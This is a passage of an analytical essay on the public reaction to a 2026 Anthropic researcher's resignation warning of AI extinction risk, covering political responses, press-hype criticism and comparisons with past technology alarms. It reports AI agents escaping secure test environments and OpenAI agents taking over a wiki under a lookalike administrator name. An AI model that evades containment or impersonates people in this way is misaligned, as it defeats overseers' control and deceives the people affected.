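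Coxon, Hubinger and Marks fall somewhere between these cases. Hubinger and Marks had their own knowledge of Anthropic's models and were not simply trusting Coxon, but all three had worked at the same company and knew the same arguments. The thousands of strangers who reposted the thread added almost no information about the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade", which paddo adopted, fits the researchers better. In a preference cascade, people who already hold a belief privately start to say so once others have.

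Nobody can confirm an availability cascade from the size of the reaction alone, because any story that spreads quickly will look like one. Researchers would need to ask the same people what they believed before and after, and how often they had come across the claim. The idea also doesn't explain why Coxon's post started a cascade and Sharma's did not. Lichtenberg noted research suggesting that the trigger is often nearly arbitrary, such as which accounts happen to share a post first. The plain wording, the resignation and Hubinger's number are the best-supported reasons Coxon's post spread so widely, but some of its spread may have been luck.

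### The political response

Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that the reaction in Washington was broader than after previous warnings from AI company staff. Democrats, including the possible presidential candidates Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the Commerce Department, called the thread "scary as hell". Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, wanted a special session on AI. OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

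Much of what politicians offered in response predated the resignation. Cruz pointed on the television programme *The View* to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Sanders had announced his ban five days before the resignation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that week, but their letters were about the behaviour of its AI agents. The thread mostly brought attention to work in progress, though a reader could easily have concluded that it had produced several bills.

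The same was true in Britain. On 4 September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair was already asking Narayan about the escape of OpenAI's agents. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted a bill, which MLex covered on the 7th in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on the 8th, the day Coxon resigned but before his evening thread. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explained that the bill would create criminal offences to enforce a ban on developing superintelligent AI. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support.

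More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September, asking him to back the bill and seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Coxon had a direct effect on one inquiry. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported on 16 September that Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, had invited Coxon to give evidence. Byrne also called the AI Security Institute to appear on 13 October, citing Coxon's resignation and warnings from Amodei and Altman. Asked what Britain could do if a company ignored safety warnings and released a dangerous model, he answered, "We don’t think the UK has safeguards to stop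 that peril". Within a week, Koopman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*, reported that Google DeepMind and Meta would also have to attend an urgent hearing. By the end of the month, Narayan was urging countries to "harden and build defenses", as Ahmed (2026) put it in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

### October to December

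By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's complaint was narrower than Coxon's and easier to investigate, since it concerned how one company worked. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

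On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the case cites the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Journalists had been unable to verify these warnings in September, and the lawsuit made them evidence of what the leaders believed, though not of the danger itself.

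On 24 November, Axios published another article about the companies' staff, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some of these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

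This claim was more serious than Coxon's in one respect, because it concerned models that already existed. It was also harder for outsiders to check than the July break-in, of which Hugging Face had its own records. Readers had to rely on what employees told Axios about tests the companies had run themselves.

It is difficult to say how much of the attention lasted, because CARMA's count of AI coverage ends in June 2026 and content analyses usually take months to appear. Automated incident lists are a poor substitute. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor logged the resignation itself in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although no AI system had done anything new that day.

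Coverage of the subject continued into late November. Public radio's On the Media covered it later in September in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, and on 23 November the psychologist Steven Pinker was still arguing about it at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). But new events usually prompted the coverage. In late September, for instance, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Reporters would have covered that even if Coxon had not resigned, so the later stories can't show how long his warning held people's interest.

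Questions in Parliament moved from Coxon's fears to the companies' decisions. On 30 November the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether the foreign secretary had spoken to American officials about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. Chris Elmore answered for the Foreign Office three days later, in *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026). He wrote that G7 foreign ministers had discussed AI safety in November and that Britain would put it at the top of the agenda during its G20 presidency, but he did not address the pause.

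Byrne had asked Anthropic why it removed so much from METR's assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the missing material. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British office, conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

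## The dispute over whether the press spread company publicity

While British MPs were pressing Anthropic for evidence in the autumn of 2026, several writers asked why reporters hadn't demanded any in September. They accused the press of advertising AI companies' products by repeating the claim that the products might soon be powerful enough to kill everybody.

### Criti-hype

The complaint is older than ChatGPT. In February 2021 the American historian of technology Lee Vinsel published an essay about "criti-hype", his name for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and helps spread them. Suppose a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer what people buy, and a film-maker then warns that the company controls people's minds. They disagree about whether this is good, but both tell the public that the company can do it, and neither has checked. Vinsel thought such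 critics neglected duller problems that people already had.

He was writing mainly about academics and other outside critics. After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, writers in several countries made a similar argument against AI researchers and the reporters who quoted them. The American technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, wrote that talk of doom "helps tech companies overstate the capabilities of their software". He thought it also distanced executives from their bad decisions and prepared the public for laws that would protect the big companies. In France, Benjamin Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, called existential risk a deliberately vague idea that attracts investors and lets the largest companies write the rules. The Irish writer Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people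 say AI will kill us*, described a hype cycle in which predictions of apocalypse help the industry raise capital.

Others put more of the blame on journalists. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), written for the French media criticism site Arrêt sur images, Thibault Prévost (2026) called the coverage a journalistic failure and a media panic that had delighted the industry. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, argued that the industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate" and was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where the claims came from.

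These arguments tend to conflate who gains from a warning, whether the person giving it is sincere, and whether it is correct. A warning can be sincere even if a company profits from it, and it can be sincere but wrong.

### Who gains from a warning

Anthropic had a great deal to gain from a good reputation in 2026. In June, it filed to sell shares to the public, after investors had valued it at nearly $1 trillion. That same week, in *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, the public radio programme On the Media interviewed the technology journalist Brian Merchant about the company's success in presenting itself as the "ethical AI company". According to the programme's summary, that image seemed to be helping the company's valuation.

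This supports the critics' argument about executives who call AI dangerous and their own companies careful, because such warnings give customers and investors a reason to choose those companies. Coxon also called AI dangerous, but he accused his own company of gambling with people's lives. In *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a *City AM* article published two days after Coxon resigned, Saskia Koopman (2026) treated his accusation as a problem for the share sale. Anthropic answered it by defending its safety record. Neither Merchant nor Koopman could point to an effect on the share price, because the shares were not yet trading.

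OpenAI was not keen to publicise one of its own accidents, though it would have been if frightening stories were simply good for business. Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how some OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. On 26 May they began editing under a name that looked like an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a nearly identical Latin one. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for months before the public did. The critics could reply that companies like publicity about dangers that are still some years away, which makes the product look powerful, but not about recent ones, which makes the company look careless. This argument is better, but it doesn't fit Coxon well, since he complained about both kinds of danger.

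News organisations also gain from frightening stories, regardless of what AI companies want. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, whose writer has also published a book on hostile coverage of technology companies, cites two examples. Microsoft's Kevin Scott said that Kevin Roose's column about the Bing chatbot was among the most-read stories in the history of *The New York Times*. A *Guardian* writer reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Editors who know such figures don't need a company's encouragement to put extinction in a headline. Bode made the same point about clicks, but it weakens his other argument, because September's coverage could have been much the same even if every AI company had hated it.

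### Whether the speakers are sincere

Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and denied it in his original posts. He gave better evidence the next day, in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their promised shares, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so staying and keeping quiet for two more months could have made him a lot of money.

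Emily Forlini, the *Fortune* reporter, thought this protected Coxon from the charge of profiting from the share sale while telling others not to. It does where Anthropic is concerned, but Coxon told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He could therefore still gain if his warning made investors more excited about AI, or lose if governments adopted the temporary ban on improving models that he had suggested. Reporters have reason to mention this interest, though the equity he gave up is also a reason to think he meant what he said.

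Some of the critics seem to accept that people in the industry believe their own claims. Bode's first column on the subject, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), described researchers who had been "spooked by their own card tricks". Ball suspected that the industry had promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it had come to believe it. People who hold such beliefs may still publicise the companies without intending to, which is closer to what Vinsel had in mind, but this criticism concerns their judgement rather than their honesty.

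Bode also attacked Coxon's judgement on other subjects. Near the end of the news cycle, Coxon told Fox News that President Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China, and agreed with him that predictions of climate doom were exaggerated. Bode took this as a sign that Coxon "might just not be a reliable narrator". The remarks are a reason to be cautious about Coxon's views on politics or the climate, but they have little bearing on what he saw while training AI models, which two senior colleagues partly confirmed.

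### Whether the claim is right

A motive to seek publicity makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. In the earlier example, a reader starts at 5 percent and thinks an insider is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real, so one warning should raise her estimate to about 9.5 percent. If the chance of good publicity makes a warning likely either way, with a probability of 90 percent if the danger is real and 80 percent if it is not, the warning should raise her estimate only to about 5.6 percent. She should lower her estimate below 5 percent only if insiders are more likely to give a warning when the danger is imaginary than when it is real.

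Bode's main objection was that Coxon and his supporters had offered "zero evidence". He was largely right about Coxon's posts. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for the news site Puck, told *Fortune* that Coxon was not revealing any non-public information about the two companies. But Bode repeatedly described the claim as being about software gaining human-level awareness, while Coxon wrote about superintelligence, which is a matter of ability. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being aware of anything, and an AI system could in principle outwit its operators in the same way. Showing that today's models are not conscious would therefore not weaken Coxon's warning.

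Bode did take some dangers seriously. He thought people might use AI agents to develop biological weapons or dismantle a power grid, and that the fear of automated hacking was "broadly authentic". Moody was somewhere in between. He disliked the word "rogue" as clickbait that obscures important issues, but he thought the recent incidents gave researchers good reason to be more concerned. By the time Coxon resigned, AI agents had escaped their test environments in three major incidents. These are evidence that companies sometimes fail to contain their agents, which is one of the assumptions behind the warning, though they don't show that AI will kill everyone.

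The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that scientists outside the companies are worried too. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and on 9 September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". Ball admitted that Hinton could not be dismissed as a foot soldier, but answered that people who build AI are not the only experts on how it will affect the world, and may be poor ones. The standfirst of his *New World* article had gone further, describing most of their predictions as wrong and saying that working in AI made people less reliable commentators.

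This argument has some merit. Training a model teaches a researcher how models behave, but not how armies, power companies or parliaments would react to one that misbehaved, and an estimate of extinction risk depends on both. By the same reasoning, historians and linguists outside the companies also lack relevant knowledge, because they have not used the unreleased models. A poor record of prediction also doesn't mean that every alarming estimate is too high, since researchers have both overestimated and underestimated AI.

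A better reason for caution is that the worried scientists are less independent of each other than they look. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a site where people have argued about AI risk for many years, boasting in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If the same arguments persuaded Hinton, his agreement with Hubinger is weaker evidence than an independent warning would be.

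### What reporters asked

On *Newsnight*, Victoria Derbyshire responded to Hinton with "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thought years of industry storytelling had prepared her and everybody else to react like that. Her reaction was understandable on live television, but viewers would have learned more if she had asked Hinton why he didn't put the chance at 1 percent or 50 percent.

Ball's complaint is harder to defend when applied to the press as a whole. On 18 September, *Le Monde* published an article by Morgane Tual explaining why the threat remained theoretical although the worries were legitimate. Her colleague Michaël Szadkowski (2026), in *Démystifier (les logiciels qui tournent avec) l'IA*, recommended it for balancing the two. He is not an impartial judge of his own newspaper, but the article is the kind of examination that Ball and Prévost said was missing. Axios had also published an explainer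 on how AI might kill people, which reported what existing systems could not do.

But such articles often came after the first reports. Tual's appeared ten days after Coxon's posts. A newspaper can repeat a number within minutes, but finding out what it is based on takes days, and fewer people read the resulting story. The critics have a good case against the first two days of coverage and a weaker one against the following two weeks.

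Ball's advice to ask where a claim comes from applies equally to insiders who describe a catastrophe and to those who praise their own products, as most did in the routine business stories of 2021 and 2022.

### Publicists and donors

If anyone was promoting the story, it may not have been an AI company. On 24 September Pirate Wires, an American news site about technology and politics, reported that the public relations firm DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, reproduces the site's summary of its report. According to the summary, DEY. represents many prominent AI safety campaigners, and Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source told Pirate Wires that the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares,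 co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

The Pirate Wires summary names no sources and includes no response from Coxon, Soares or the firm. The claim is plausible, since *The Wall Street Journal* had its interview ready minutes before Coxon posted, but that shows only that he had planned the announcement with a newspaper. If the report is correct, his denial was misleading, and journalists who accepted interviews through the firm should have mentioned its role. The rest of the story would change less than Pirate Wires implied, because Hubinger's public agreement probably mattered more than any television appearance a publicist could arrange.

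The report is also hard to reconcile with the charge that the press spread company publicity. Campaigners like Soares want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence, so a firm working for them would have been promoting a campaign against Anthropic's business.

Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, has long worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. This connection doesn't disprove the Pirate Wires report, just as a publicist's involvement wouldn't disprove Coxon's warning, but readers might want to know about either.

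Freethink makes a similar complaint about money, arguing that reporters who quote warnings of catastrophe rarely mention the donors behind the organisations that give them, above all the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and, before his conviction for fraud, Sam Bankman-Fried. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of 2023, had received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency two years earlier, so reporters who describe it as a small nonprofit give readers the wrong idea. The three donors are hard to place on one side of the argument, because Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's company all invested in Anthropic in its early years.

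Some of the same money also funds journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose donors have included Moskovitz's foundation, pays the salaries of reporters at established newsrooms, including *Time* and NBC News. Tarbell says donors have no say in what the reporters write, and NBC has disclosed the support in a reporter's biography. Vox has disclosed in AI articles from its Future Perfect section that an early Anthropic investor's foundation helps fund the section and that Vox's parent company has a partnership with OpenAI.

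The second disclosure shows that AI companies also pay news organisations. The Associated Press and the owner of *The Wall Street Journal* have licensed their articles to OpenAI, and OpenAI has helped pay for local newsrooms at Axios. All three outlets still reported Coxon's accusations against OpenAI. A newsroom can disclose a possible influence and promise independence, but researchers would have to compare how funded and unfunded reporters covered the same events to find out whether the money affects coverage.

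### Too little alarm, or too few answers

Other journalists thought the coverage had failed because Coxon's warning was too vague. A friend who reports on arts and culture asked Forlini in a group chat for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini couldn't answer the second half, and blamed Coxon because he hadn't named a project the companies could shut down or a leader who should resign, or shared emails showing that executives had ignored a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quoted, accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. Forlini didn't go that far, and thought a warning with few details might make it easier for other employees to speak, because they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything first.

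In December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) made the same complaint in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, a column in *The Irish Times*. She found it strange that people who give such warnings never seem able to point to projects or companies that could be shut down. This is too sweeping, because Coxon named two companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving models, and the nonprofits that sued in November named five. The latest "doomsday klaxon" in O'Connell's column was itself a call from technology companies for a very specific remedy, the adoption of post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. But Coxon gave no evidence of particular wrongdoing, which regulators would need to punish anybody.

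Hugh Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, made a related complaint, that media coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Reporters cannot tell readers whether AI will kill them, but they can find out which steps in the argument experts dispute and what would change those experts' minds. The early stories contained little of either. Some coverage played down the danger, as when the AP's short report left out the support from Coxon's colleagues.

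### Rewriting one sentence

On 21 September a columnist asked readers of The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) whether it was still worth investing in a pension. The tone was light, and the standfirst put the odds of humans surviving until 2030 at almost 90 percent. Without the joke, the headline's premise is this:

> AI has a 10 percent chance of killing us all by 2030.

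The sentence combines Hubinger's estimate, which covered the next ten years, with Coxon's date, much as some of the first reports had done. Forlini had reported the estimate with the right period eleven days earlier, so the confusion was avoidable. The sentence also presents one man's opinion as an established fact about AI.

A reporter who could call Hubinger might ask what the number is made of. If extinction would require superintelligence, then

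$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{superintelligence}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{superintelligence})$$

with everything measured over the same ten years. One researcher might think superintelligence 80 percent likely and the chance of extinction 15 percent if it arrives. Another might say 20 percent and 60 percent. Both would tell a reporter "12 percent", although the first thinks people would probably survive superintelligence and the second thinks they probably would not. The reporter could also ask whether the estimate assumes that governments do nothing, and what the researcher expects to see in the next year or two if he is right. Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If he had said what would count as "out of control", readers could check.

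Even without that call, the public record in September was enough for something like this:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, though he considers current models low-risk. The estimate is his personal judgement, and nobody can measure the risk. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, with no time limit.

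A longer story should also say whether Hubinger owns shares in Anthropic. If space is short, the headline could still be "Anthropic scientist puts chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%", which is shorter than the one about the pension.

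## How the present alarm compares with earlier ones

There is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent. In September 2026 many writers looked to alarms about other technologies instead. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column on the Irish site TechCentral, listed grey goo, "Frankenfoods" and the "bicycle face" that Victorians thought women would get from cycling. It predicted that in 30 years somebody would be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. The headline of The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) makes the opposite case, that people shouldn't wait to see who was right.

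### Five alarms and the present one

| Alarm | Who raised it | Harm feared | Timetable | Evidence at the time | Remedy proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and jobs, 1928–40 | Journalists, union leaders, some economists | Too little work to go round | Already happening | Counts of workers displaced by single machines | Shorter hours, a "science holiday" | Nearly full employment by 1944, but many lost livelihoods |
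| Automation, 1955–66 | Union leaders, academics, activists | Permanent mass unemployment | Under way and getting worse | Factory examples, recession figures | Guaranteed income, shorter hours | 9.5 million more private jobs in five years, but lasting local decline |
| Nuclear power, 1970s | Campaigners, some scientists and engineers | A reactor accident beyond control | None | Working reactors, small accidents, disputed calculations | Stricter rules or closure | No deaths at Three Mile Island, but a deadly disaster at Chernobyl in 1986 |
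| Nanotechnology, 2000–04 | A computer scientist, then newspapers | Self-copying machines that consume everything | Mostly none | Arithmetic, but no such machine | Giving up the research | No such machine so far |
| Particle collider, 2008 | Two plaintiffs | A black hole that swallows the Earth | Soon after the start | Speculative physics, with strong evidence against | A court-ordered delay | No harm |
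| AI, 2023–26 | Researchers, company heads and staff | Mass job losses, loss of control, extinction | Mostly one to ten years | Fast gains on tests, real break-outs, but no takeover | From audits to a permanent ban on superintelligence | Not yet known |

Of the five earlier alarms, the three about machines that already existed were partly right, while the two about things nobody had seen, self-copying nanomachines and black holes made in a laboratory, were wrong. AI falls between these groups because systems that do skilled work and break out of tests exist, but a system that could defeat every attempt to stop it does not. Five cases are too few to show that alarms about existing machines are generally more accurate.

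The present alarm comes with more dates than most earlier ones did. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, objected when Jacob Coxon told CNN that humans might not be here in five years, but people can at least check a forecast like that. Some older alarms also had dates. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

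In 2008, physicists could defend the collider by pointing out that cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions without harm. There is no comparable evidence for AI, because nobody has built a superintelligence, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no historical precedents "or even close analogies" from which to estimate the risk. Researchers can't yet make up for this by looking inside the models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledges that they understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens there, according to Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. Nobody can therefore give the kind of reassurance about AI that physicists gave about the collider, though this isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

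### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben tries to explain why such alarms keep returning. She begins with an American pediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Parents now worry about smartphones in much the same terms. Orben names the pattern after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever, and divides it into four stages.

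**Panic creation.** People come to see a new technology as a force that changes society and that society can't steer. In one survey that Orben cites, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. AI fits this well, since newspapers have often treated its arrival as unavoidable. It fits less well in that people who fear extinction expect to die with everybody else, while in Orben's cases people mostly worry about others, usually the young, and the critics seem to think themselves immune.

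**Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by standing up to the companies, then leave scientists to find the answers. In the 1950s American politicians restricted comic books after a psychiatrist blamed them for delinquency, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. Britain's AI Security Institute looks like another example of outsourcing, but it differs from Orben's psychologists in its access to evidence. Anyone studying radio could buy one in a shop, whereas AI companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced AI.

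**Wheel reinvention.** Without a theory to build on, researchers start again with each technology. They first ask whether it harms users in general, treating the technology as one thing and all users as alike. They find only later that the effects depend on the person and the content. Pollsters who ask about "AI" also treat it as one thing, but Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the term may refer to a method, a single model, an application or a speculative future system. Safety researchers have an advantage over child psychologists because they can change an instruction and rerun a test a hundred times. But the critics who compared studies of scheming AI with the old ape-language research were complaining that safety researchers, too, had started again without learning from earlier work.

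In earlier alarms, good evidence arrived only after people had come to depend on the technology and it was hard to change. Public worry then moved to a newer technology. Evidence about AI also lags, because models become too capable for existing tests within months. But warnings of extinction from AI became less frequent after 2023 and returned in 2026 without another technology becoming the main worry in between, because each new generation of AI models can renew the alarm.

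Familiarity also calms people. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology weakens the belief that it corrupts the young. That is reasonable when people have used the technology they feared, but they learn little about an unreleased model from using a chatbot every day.

Orben's cycle describes how societies react to a technology, and they could go through all four stages whether it is harmless or deadly. She wrote that truly harmful technologies might not exist yet but that it was "just a matter of time" until they did. Since conclusive evidence usually comes too late, she suggested that governments act early, monitor the results and correct their mistakes. This is sensible advice for most of what people fear from AI, such as lost jobs or fraud, but it would not help if a mistake left nobody able to correct it.

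### "Past alarms were wrong"

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, "has sparked a moral panic" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He wants readers to conclude that AI will turn out fine too.

A careful version of this argument uses a base rate, the share of similar warnings that came true in the past. *On AI Doom*, a Substack essay, argues that if every generation had predicted armageddon with arguments that sounded good at the time, it would be rational to disregard most present fears, even if the arguments for them sounded good too. A sceptic would not have to find the flaw in each argument, because people would have a record of missing such flaws. The essay then questions whether history fits this description. Scientifically serious fears of human extinction began only with nuclear weapons, so there are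 few cases to count.

Lists of failed alarms also depend on who compiles them. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten listed dangers that people had worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He was answering people who argued that AI must be safe because earlier generations had worried needlessly about coffee. That argument works only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he thought nobody had shown that they are. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake when it treats one famous physicist's wrong claim that nuclear power was impossible as evidence about superintelligence.

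Some famous false alarms were partly right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) starts his list of alarms with a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. European civilisation survived, and armies hardly used the chemical weapons people feared. But the next war did come, and killed more than 50 million people.

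Hansen and Tickner came closer to a proper count in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 health and environmental alarms that other writers had called false and checked each against later science. About a third turned out to be real risks, and another third were still undecided. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that a government had regulated the activity and that scientists later had high confidence the risk was not real. One was the American swine flu scare of 1976, in which the government's response caused some deaths. The remaining cases included alarms that no government had acted on, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism.

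Suppose that exactly 29 of the 88 were real and 29 undecided, which leaves 26 others besides the four false alarms. The share of alarms that were right then depends on which cases a person counts:

| Cases counted | Right | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risks and confirmed false alarms | 29 | 33 | 88% |
| The same, plus undecided cases counted as wrong | 29 | 62 | 47% |
| All 88, with everything but real risks counted as wrong | 29 | 88 | 33% |

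The highest figure is too generous to the alarmists because it leaves out the vaccine scare. The lowest figure is still far from zero, even though it counts every open question in the sceptics' favour and the cases came from lists of alarms that critics thought were mistaken.

None of this gives a rate for extinction, which has happened to humanity in none of the cases. A common rule for estimating the chance of something that has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials is

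$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

After three serious warnings and no extinctions, the rule gives a 20 percent chance that the next warning ends in extinction. After 30 warnings it gives about 3 percent, and after 300 about 0.3 percent. Someone who counts only physicists' warnings about nuclear war, grey goo and the collider will therefore get a much higher number than someone who includes every failed prophecy. Because the rule treats all these warnings as equally good, the answer depends almost entirely on which ones are counted.

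Forecasters have disagreed by a similar amount. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, put it at 0.38 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* attributes the disagreement partly to how much weight each group gave to base rates.

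A harm may also fail to occur because people heeded the warning. Shariatmadari counts Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000, among the predictions that history proved wrong. But programmers had spent years repairing the software. Their work probably prevented some failures, though it can't be the whole explanation, because countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems. Mueller, a sceptic about AI doom, approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial that human society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint prevented past disasters, the fact that they didn't happen is no reason to abandon it now.

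The record of extinctions is also unusual because only survivors can read it. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face ten dangers. If each danger has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 350 planets will survive all ten. If the chance is 1 percent, about 900 will. Historians on every surviving planet will report that none of the ten alarms came true, whether their planet was safe or lucky. Some philosophers answer that survival is still evidence of safety, since more of the safe planets survive. Others doubt that people can reason as if they had been picked at random from all the planets. Smaller disasters and near misses leave witnesses, so they are better evidence of the danger than humanity's survival is.

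### "This time is different"

People who reject the comparison with past panics often point out that the warnings now come from the people building AI. Even the TechCentral columnist called this "a genuinely new development". *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026), a *Newsday* column of 6 December, reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had appealed to Congress that week. They proposed independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block unsafe releases. Dobie wrote that people who pose a threat rarely ask others to stop them.

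People who built a technology have warned about it before, though rarely. In June 1945, before the first atomic test, a group of scientists working on the bomb in Chicago told the US government that using it without warning would start an arms race. They thought other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The general in charge of the project expected the Soviet Union to need much longer, but it tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years after the scientists' warning.

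Scientists were less reliable about what governments would do with the bombs. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist, said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. None has gone off in a war since 1945. The 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others, which Dobie quotes, called on people to change their thinking in order to survive. Arms treaties and the fear of retaliation may be part of the reason people survived, so it is hard to judge whether the manifesto was right.

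Other insiders' warnings have also had a mixed record. In 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division over safety. One had worried that the containment around a common type of reactor could fail in a serious accident. In 2011, after a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima in Japan, three reactors of that type melted down and released radiation. By contrast, the biologists who asked their colleagues to pause gene-splicing in 1974 turned out to have overestimated the danger. In October 2026 a reader's letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026) urged AI companies to hold a conference like the one those biologists held. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024) describes two insiders in computing, Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum, both of MIT. Weizenbaum published a critique of AI in 1976.

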